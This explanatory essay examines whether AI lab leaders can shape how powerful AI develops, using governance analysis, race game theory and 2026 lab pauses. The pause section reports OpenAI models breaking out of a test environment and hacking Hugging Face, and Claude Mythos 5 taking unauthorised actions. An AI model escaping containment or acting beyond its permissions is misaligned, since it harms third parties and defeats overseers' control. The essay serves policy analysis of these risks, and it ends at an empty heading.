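# Whether AI labs and their leaders can influence how powerful AI develops, and which actions give them the most leverage

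## Who the labs are, and what it means to influence an outcome

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in the field call these companies labs and the most capable models at any given time the frontier. At the end of 2026 the best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. Several of their leaders have said that the technology could become dangerous and that no single company can safely slow it down. That raises the question of how much those leaders can change, and which of their actions would change the most.

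A lab leader is a person with authority over a lab's main decisions, usually the chief executive or a founder. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it. OpenAI's leaders are Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk heads xAI.

Google DeepMind is a less clear case because Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis has endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted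 Axios column. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero", though he also promised to keep human oversight of the process. Hassabis's statements are now weaker evidence of Google's plans than they were a year earlier.

Very little time separates the labs. Amodei has estimated that the gap between American frontier companies is rarely more than a few months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both estimates come from one chief executive, but Google's recent history fits them. Morris recounts in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the Financial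 Times interview, that the research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's chances in the race at zero in August 2026, and that by November Google's staff were celebrating a return to the top of the rankings.

### Why the question matters

The labs expect AI to take over much of the work of AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which can then do the same. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, which does that work faster and better. As the interval between generations shrinks, people have less time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

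Part of this is already routine. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, and Kavukcuoglu attributes the recent jump in the abilities of Google's models to self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that the process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor with no human involvement, but he does not believe one can yet.

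Many others at the labs share his concern. By the latest count, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement on the risk that AI capabilities accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, along with the heads of research or management at two smaller labs, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend) at Anthropic. He has gone further than the statement, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

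Nobody can check a figure like Hubinger's, and other executives have sounded more optimistic. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) contrasts his remark with his peers' darker views. Some also suspect salesmanship. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, describes hearing such warnings since 2019 and points out that Amodei's latest came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Despite these doubts, influence still matters, both for knowing who can reduce the danger if it is real and for knowing whether leaders can get the rules they ask for even if they exaggerate.

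### Who else shapes the outcome

Lab leaders depend on investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company told prospective buyers in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches. But shareholders do not always press for speed. Morris writes that Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a single day after investors reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. They objected to the expense for reasons unrelated to safety, but a smaller budget would still slow a lab.

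Employees have a different kind of influence, because few people can extend what a frontier model does and rivals bid heavily for them. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that this scarcity gives researchers more power than their chief executives. His best evidence is that when a lab's board dismissed its chief executive, the employees got him back by threatening to leave together. That is evidence of collective power, though the employees used it to support their chief executive. He also concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, that executives control the training budgets, and that when people resign in protest, others replace them, often with similar ideas.

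Labs also depend on suppliers. They train their models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which are sold mainly by Nvidia and rented out by cloud companies. A lab that cannot obtain this computing power cannot train a frontier model, whatever its leader wants. Google depends less on suppliers because it designs chips of its own. Amodei judged in January 2026 that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If he is right, American export rules can constrain Chinese developers without their consent, which very few other measures can do.

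Governments could in principle bind every lab within their borders, but the Trump administration has largely resisted doing so. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not. American states have so far led on regulation, as Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), and policymakers in Washington have argued over whether federal law should override state laws. The Chinese government has the same power over Chinese labs. If only one of the two governments adopts a limit, the other country's developers remain free to continue.

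The last group is developers who release their models openly. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An agreement among the largest labs would not affect models already published, and it would bind developers who publish models later only if they joined.

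### Influence, leverage and the ungoverned scenario

To influence an outcome is to make it different from what it would otherwise have been. Suppose that a lab cancels a powerful new model on safety grounds, and a rival releases an equivalent model a month later. The cancellation may have cost the lab a lot of money, but it has changed little, because the world gets the same capability about a month late. The example is plausible because American labs are only months apart in capability.

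Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens if an actor takes an action and what would have happened without it. Leverage is counterfactual influence per unit of what the action costs the actor:

counterfactual influence = (outcome with the action) − (outcome without it)

leverage = counterfactual influence ÷ cost to the actor

Some invented figures illustrate the distinction. Suppose cancelling the model costs the lab $1 billion and delays the capability by one month. The leverage is one month of delay per billion dollars. Now suppose the lab instead spends $50 million campaigning for a law that would make every developer wait three months, and the campaign has a one in ten chance of success. The expected delay is only 0.3 months, but the leverage is six months per billion dollars. One action can therefore have more leverage but less influence than another, and a lab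 that can afford only one of them has to decide whether it wants more leverage or more influence.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an action, so any claim about its influence depends on an estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, chiefly because rivals copy its safety practices. He also grants that being ahead accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices fall well short of what safety requires (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both men are comparing the real world with an imagined one without Anthropic. The evidence for Amodei's side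 is largely his own account of how other companies reacted when recruits turned them down. This makes some influence on rivals plausible but doesn't establish whether Anthropic raises or lowers risk overall.

How much a leader can change also depends on the rules in force. The ungoverned scenario is a future in which no binding national or international rule limits how labs build the most powerful AI. The United States was close to it at the end of 2026, at least at the federal level. Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for slower development, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. There are reasons to think that a leader has little influence in such conditions, and more where they can help bring about a binding rule.

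### Timing, safety and control

"Influence over AI" can mean at least three things. A leader may affect whether and when anyone builds powerful AI, how safely developers build it, or who controls it.

Leaders who agree about the danger often disagree about which of these should come first. Amodei's November essay focuses on safety. He writes that how AI is built matters as well as whether it is built, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose. Bessent puts control first, saying that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* reports that Pachocki worries about control in another sense, that a small number of people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts. In January 2025, Zuckerberg's answer to that kind of worry was to spread the technology widely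 through open models, so that no one company or government controls it (Pillay).

An action can do well on one count and badly on another, so a single score for "influence" would hide these differences. Open release disperses control, but it also gives the model to people who will remove its safeguards. A lab that publishes a method for detecting deception in its models may make every developer's work safer without changing when powerful AI arrives. Amodei wants Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next. Such a law would slow development and might improve safety, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's programme as a whole imposes fixed costs that large labs can absorb and small companies cannot. If Sacks is right, any gain in timing and safety would come with more concentrated control.

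### Five tests for an action

Five questions make it possible to compare actions as unlike as a cancelled training run and a treaty.

1. How many developers does the action reach? An internal rule reaches one lab. A state or national law reaches the developers within its jurisdiction, and a restriction on chips reaches everyone who needs to buy them. Amodei sorted his proposals of September 2026 in much this way, into a step that Anthropic could take alone, a step for companies in democratic countries together, and a step that needs authoritarian governments as well.

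2. What would have happened without it? The answer calls for a baseline, such as a rival's release date or the lab's own earlier plan, and outsiders often lack one. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off a training run by at least six weeks, nobody outside the company had seen the original date, as Tech Trenches complains. The same newsletter accepts that something moved, since the prospectus also disclosed a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk.

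3. Does it survive a rival's refusal? A published safety technique keeps its value for those who use it even if one lab ignores it. A shared slowdown may not last, because the lab that refuses gains ground on those that comply, and they then have a reason to give up. Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes the pressure at close range: on several occasions, she told Pillay, AI teams have had to skip steps in order to beat a competitor to a launch.

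4. What does it cost the lab? Revenue is the obvious item, and a lead over rivals is another. Recruits and the patience of shareholders belong in the sum too. So does future influence, since on Amodei's own account a leading company can pull others upward with more force than one that trails. A lab that gives up its place at the frontier for the sake of a small delay may have less say over everything that follows.

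5. How could it backfire? Sacks's complaint is one of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation toward the interests of the industry it is meant to control. A start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, raises a separate worry in Freedom Bunker: Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Supporters of a slowdown see hazards too. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, signed the employees' statement and attached a warning that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

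## The argument that a lab leader can change little while AI is ungoverned

While AI is ungoverned, a lab leader can slow or stop their own company, but no rule requires other companies to follow. Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously conclude that a lab leader can change very little. Their argument has four premises.

1. If one lab stops, others reach the same capability soon afterwards.
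2. Directors, investors or colleagues can overrule or replace a leader who tries to stop.
3. One lab's careful system does not prevent another lab's careless one.
4. If a lab came close to being able to stop all the others, governments would challenge it first.

If all four are true, a leader who holds back gives the lead to someone else, and a leader who races ahead to make the outcome safe cannot keep others from making it unsafe. The remaining option is to help establish a rule that binds every lab.

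Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In an online supplement to the book, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they apply the first two premises to Sam Altman. They write that if he tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its investor Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. If he succeeded, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese lab DeepSeek or someone else would carry on.

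They also claim that a leader in Altman's position could easily increase the danger but can do little to reduce it. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the leading lab would build a dangerous system in ten months and its nearest rival would do so in thirteen. If the leading lab halves its schedule, the system arrives five months earlier, whereas if it cancels the project, the system arrives only three months later. If the rival cancels instead, the date doesn't change.

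### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, finds that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The same article says that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has kept the lead for long. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company then retook the lead with Claude Opus 5.5.

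If the four-month figure is taken at face value, then even if every closed lab froze its models at today's level, open developers would reach that level in about four months and then pass it. If only one lab paused, the delay would probably be shorter, because its American rivals are close behind.

However, the delay caused by a pause could differ from the lag between two developers that are both advancing. Followers learn from leaders by seeing which abilities are possible, studying published methods and sometimes training on a leading model's answers. Without a leader to follow, they might take longer than four months. An average over many tests can also hide a longer lag in a particular dangerous skill. On the other hand, a lab that stops frees researchers, customers and rented chips for its competitors, which would shorten the delay. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so premise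 1 is well supported for delays of months, but the exact number is uncertain.

Falling behind would also be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. A lab that released nothing for six months would be left selling only models of the age that brought in less than 20% of that revenue. This comparison overstates the loss if all labs slow down together, because customers would have no newer models to switch to. But it is a fair warning about holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same.

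### Who can overrule a lab leader

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the best-known test of premise 2. On November 17 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there. Within five days Altman had agreed to return as chief executive. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the four directors who had removed him, left the board. Sutskever had by then signed the employees' letter himself.

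The OpenAI crisis only partly supports the premise. A board with full legal authority removed a lab leader overnight, but he then beat the board because staff and investors backed him. Neither group, however, was defending a decision to stop. Many employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had built products on the company's models. A chief executive who tried to close the company would be asking the same people to give that up.

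This makes the prediction about Altman plausible but does not prove it. The board did not dismiss him over a safety decision, so his dismissal did not reveal how staff would have split over one. Opinion inside the labs has since shifted, as the *Pacing the Frontier* statement shows. But the statement's signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They might support a leader who negotiated a joint slowdown but resist one who stopped alone.

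Premise 2 is weak for Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because each has so much control over his company. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot remove him. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, concentrated power with him when it listed in 2026, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But voting control equally protects a leader who refuses to slow down. The Straits Times also reports that Meta resisted shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

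Google is different because the people with the votes do not run the lab. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of votes at Alphabet, also through ten-vote shares. They could replace Sundar Pichai or Koray Kavukcuoglu, but Brin's record suggests he would want a successor who also tried to win the AI race. In 2025 he pushed Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win it, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. At OpenAI, a reorganisation in October 2025 left the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to appoint the company's directors. It did not give Altman a controlling block of votes, so the board could dismiss him again.

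Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, describes a more elaborate arrangement. Seven co-founders belong to a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast that vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Amodei's own shares carry only 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says it exerts influence through the directors it chooses. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

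Public investors therefore cannot prevent Amodei from stopping, but his six co-founders could turn the controlling vote against him, and a majority of the board could remove him. Anthropic's legal form gives him some protection, because a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects.

Even a leader nobody can outvote has to meet the lab's financial commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and owes $69.8 billion of that within twelve months, The Tech Portal reports. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Without revenue, that would cover less than two years of payments at the first year's rate. A lab could stop training new models and keep selling old ones for a while,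 but suppliers would still expect payment whether or not it used the chips.

Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own and would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. In his reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. The voting structure lets the founders keep Amodei's promise, but it doesn't show how much delay they would accept while competitors kept going.

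### Whether a careful winner could protect everyone

Some researchers join a lab because they believe it is the most responsible one and want it to win. The LessWrong contributor testdrivenzen objects that winning does not end the danger. If the winner builds a safe system and does nothing more, another developer can release an unsafe one a month later. The winner would have to prevent everyone else from building AI irresponsibly, a step that people in the field call a pivotal act.

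A company that could do this would have power over every government, and testdrivenzen asks why governments would let it get that far. Writers on international security give reasons to think they would not. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that beliefs about a rival's AI matter as much as the facts. A government might act preventively because it feared that a rival would soon have the ability to disarm it, even if that ability was a fantasy. It could act covertly, through sabotage, cyberattack or assassination.

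In the same collection, James Fearon suggests that a winner would struggle even without such interference. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against such a power. If a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely coerce a nuclear-armed rival, a company could hardly do so.

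Premise 4 has a gap because governments can only challenge what they notice. If a lab's abilities jumped sharply in a few weeks of internal use, officials might learn of it late. So far, labs have tended to announce such advances. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws. Axios reports that this disclosure pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. A lab could also offer its system to its own government and act with official backing. This might escape the objection, but the government would then largely make the decisions, and other nuclear powers would still have reason to object.

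### The race as a game

The first premise explains why one lab's restraint achieves little. Game theory helps explain why labs and countries keep racing even when they would all prefer a slower pace. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, modelled the problem as a game between two countries. They assume that each country sets the pace and its companies follow.

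Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons or a war between great powers.

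Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and country 2's mirror them.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose first that country 2 accelerates. Both countries then pay c whatever country 1 does, so country 1 gains nothing in safety by holding back and only lowers its chance of winning. Accelerating improves its payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If country 2 stays at the baseline, accelerating brings the same improvement but also brings on the cost. It pays only if

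(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. When c is the larger side, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers to match what it expects the other to choose, whether that is the baseline or acceleration.

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side of the inequality is 20. The next table gives country 1's payoffs for one cost below 20 and one above it.

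| Who accelerates | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Country 1 only | 70 | 50 |
| Country 2 only | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 30 |

If the cost is 10, country 1 is tempted to break any agreement, because doing so raises its payoff from 60 to 70. If the cost is 30, breaking the agreement lowers its payoff from 60 to 50, so the temptation disappears. But it would still accelerate if it thought country 2 was about to, because a payoff of 30 is better than 10. Fear of the catastrophe therefore gives the countries a reason to keep an agreement, but doesn't ensure that they reach one.

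Under this inequality, if the cost starts at 10, any one of three changes would end the dilemma: a cost above 20, a benefit to the loser (B) above 60, or a chance of winning at the slower pace above 37.5%. Governments could come to believe the cost is higher as evidence of danger accumulated. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI would raise B. The chance of winning at the slower pace would rise above 37.5% if cutting safety work turned out to save little time.

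Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Both earn something from ordinary AI products in the meantime. Let C be a country's interim return when both hold to the baseline, and F its return when it alone accelerates. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

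((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the values above and c = 10, if there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint has to return about 1.1 more per round than racing. If that chance is 50%, restraint has to return 10 more. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggests that companies currently get a higher interim return from racing, which would make an agreement even harder to keep.

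The countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour. Each might keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. That threat deters cheating only if each country can detect the other's cheating, so the result depends on verification, the means of checking that each side is keeping the agreement.

A lab leader can learn only so much from the model, which has two players with identical payoffs and information and treats the arrival of AGI as certain. It also assumes that a single accelerating country brings on the whole cost, which is why restraint is worthless against a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that risk might instead grow with the number of countries accelerating. If each one adds half of c, the benefit of accelerating becomes (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c/2 whatever the rival does. With the same invented values,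 any total cost above 40 then makes restraint the better choice even when the other side races. So the value of one actor's caution depends on whether each careless developer adds to the danger or one is enough to produce all of it.

### Five labs and one rule

Suppose each of five labs adds its own independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%.

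Suppose one lab cuts its own risk from 10% to 2%. The total becomes 1 − (0.98 × 0.9⁴), or about 36%. The lab has removed four-fifths of its own risk, and the total has fallen by 5.2 percentage points. If a binding rule instead brings all five labs down to 2%, the total becomes 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, a fall of 31.3 points.

Dividing 5.2 by 31.3 gives 0.17, so if a lab leader can raise the chance of such a rule by about 17 percentage points, that is worth as much as all of the lab's own caution. The leader can do both, but the comparison matters when the lab has enough money, attention or political goodwill for only one, or when it is considering giving up its influence on the rule to be more careful itself.

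The asymmetry that Yudkowsky and Soares describe also appears in these numbers. A lab that eliminates its own risk lowers the total risk from 41% to 34%, while a lab that recklessly raises its own risk to 50% pushes the total to 67%. But the asymmetry depends on the starting point. The leader of a lab already at 50% can lower the total from 67% to 41% just by matching its rivals' level of risk, so the leader of the most dangerous lab can do the most good through internal caution.

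One lab's caution also reduces the total risk less when there are more labs. With two labs at 10% risk each, one lab's caution cuts the total from 19% to 12%, and its leader would have to raise the chance of a rule by 48 percentage points to achieve as much. With ten labs, the total starts at 65%, and the same caution cuts it by only 3 percentage points. If capable open models add many more developers, they reduce what any one lab can do by itself.

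All these probabilities are invented, and so is the assumption that the labs' risks are independent. The table shows the results under other assumptions. Its last column gives how much the chance of a rule would have to rise to be worth as much as one lab's caution.

| Assumption | No lab is careful | One lab is careful | A rule binds all five | Equivalent increase in the rule's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
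| Risks are independent | 41% | 36% | 10% | 17 points |
| The first lab blocks the rest | 10% | 8.4% | 2% | 20 points |
| All labs share the same flaw | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0 points |
| Two of four rivals copy the careful lab | 41% | 24% | 10% | 55 points |

The second row drops premises 3 and 4. If the first lab to succeed can stop the others, only that lab's risk counts, which gives a careful lab a reason to try to win. In this row, each lab is equally likely to be first. If the careful lab were certain to be first, the total risk would be 2%, as low as with a rule. But racing can cancel the benefit of being careful. Suppose it doubles the lab's chance of being first from 20% to 40% but raises the lab's own risk from 2% to 8%. The total risk is then 9.2%, compared with 8.4% if the lab had stayed slow and careful.

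A training method that every lab uses might give all their models the same flaw. One lab could not prevent a resulting catastrophe by fixing only its own model, because the other labs' models would still have the flaw. A rule binding every lab would help, and so would finding the flaw and publishing a fix that they all adopt. If labs do share such a flaw, open safety research is a better choice for a lab than stopping development or trying to win the race.

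When rivals copy the careful lab, its leader's influence more than triples. To achieve as much through politics, the leader would have to raise the chance of a rule by 55 percentage points, which few companies could do. If rivals copy safety practices on this scale, the argument that leaders can change little is wrong even if no government acts. But the evidence on copying is mixed, and adopting a visible practice may not reduce a rival's risk by the amount used in the calculation.

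### What the argument may leave out

Amodei thinks the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He grants much of premise 1, since he thinks stopping AI development is infeasible as well as undesirable. He disputes premise 3, arguing that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against systems that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

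In the five-lab example, if the careful lab's system prevented a quarter of the catastrophes that the other four would cause, each rival's risk would fall from 10% to 7.5% and the total risk would fall to 28%, compared with 36% from the careful lab's caution alone. This protection might well work against cyberattacks, where a defender can find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them. It is harder to see how a careful company would contain a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Amodei does not measure how much protection a careful lab would provide.

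His other answer is that rivals copy safety practices, an effect he calls the race to the top. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, gives reasons why competition might work this way. Companies have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products to the extent that customers want safety and can recognise it. Forethought does not claim to know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners. The incentive from customers is probably weakest for the gravest risks, because customers can easily see whether a model leaks their data but not whether it would deceive its developers a year from now.

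A second reply is that someone has to be at the frontier when governments write the rules. Officials learn what the most capable models can do largely from the companies that have them, as the Mythos disclosure showed. Axios reported that Altman told reporters in 2026 that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' petition. In their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose giving leading companies a formal role in a "cartel" of states and firms that would enforce standards distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. Firms would join to win government business and keep their access to markets.

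Yudkowsky and Soares think that this sort of access does more harm than good. They want a globally coordinated halt, and they would have governments consult experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance. They don't think people who are good at building ever more capable AI should get a veto over plans to shut that work down. They also expected lab leaders to object strongly to any plan that would work. The calls for slower development in 2026 count somewhat against that prediction, but Amodei still opposes a halt. A leader's access is most useful if the goal is pacing, a deliberate slowing of capabilities that gives safety work time to keep up, and much less useful if the goal is a halt.

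The reply tends to omit a drawback of being at the frontier: a lab has to keep improving its models to stay there, which shortens the time available to write the rules. By the calculation above, a leader who adds 17 points of risk-reducing political influence has made up for a good deal of carelessness. But nobody has shown that being at the frontier gives any lab that much influence, and leaders have an obvious interest in overestimating it.

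The last reply is that even a short delay may matter if it comes at the right time. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used the time for alignment research, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. A lab with a three-month lead can add at most three months of that time by stopping alone. However, Forethought argues that safety work matters most between human-level and superintelligent AI, when researchers can study the systems they are worried about. A few weeks of delay then could help more than a year beforehand, especially if the AI systems can do much of the safety research.

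On this view, a lead is useful because it lets whoever holds it slow down later. Forethought applies this to countries, arguing that the further ahead the United States is, the more slowly it can go at the crucial time. The same reasoning could justify a lab in racing now so that it can pause later, but it could also excuse racing indefinitely. Forethought warns that a country that has built up its lead to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down when the moment comes. A company that has promised growth to shareholders could face a similar difficulty.

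Delay at that stage is not always safe either. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. On either view, a lab that pauses at a critical moment does more good if it tells governments what it has found and why it has stopped, because a secret pause uses up the lab's lead and leaves everyone else uncertain.

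## Pauses and delays by single labs in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or stopped training more than once in 2026, while their rivals were free to continue. This is called unilateral restraint, where a lab delays, limits or stops work without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. The 2026 cases give a rough idea of how much time it gains and what its downsides are.

### Anthropic's hold on Mythos

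Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. It announced Mythos in April but gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that used the model to scan critical infrastructure for such flaws, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Anthropic continued to sell its other models. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches.

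The AI researcher David Bau considered Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos a more serious sacrifice than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), he recalls that OpenAI's gesture felt like theatre because the company had nothing at stake. Anthropic had a product that customers would have paid for. However, Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

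A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments. Withholding the model protects outsiders from misuse and gives them time to fix their software, but it does little to slow recursive self-improvement inside the lab.

### Training pauses in the summer

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI gave this account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it was also responding to early evidence that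 its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not estimate what the delays cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. The system continues to use computing power now that the pause has ended.

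Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

### OpenAI's September pause and shelved model

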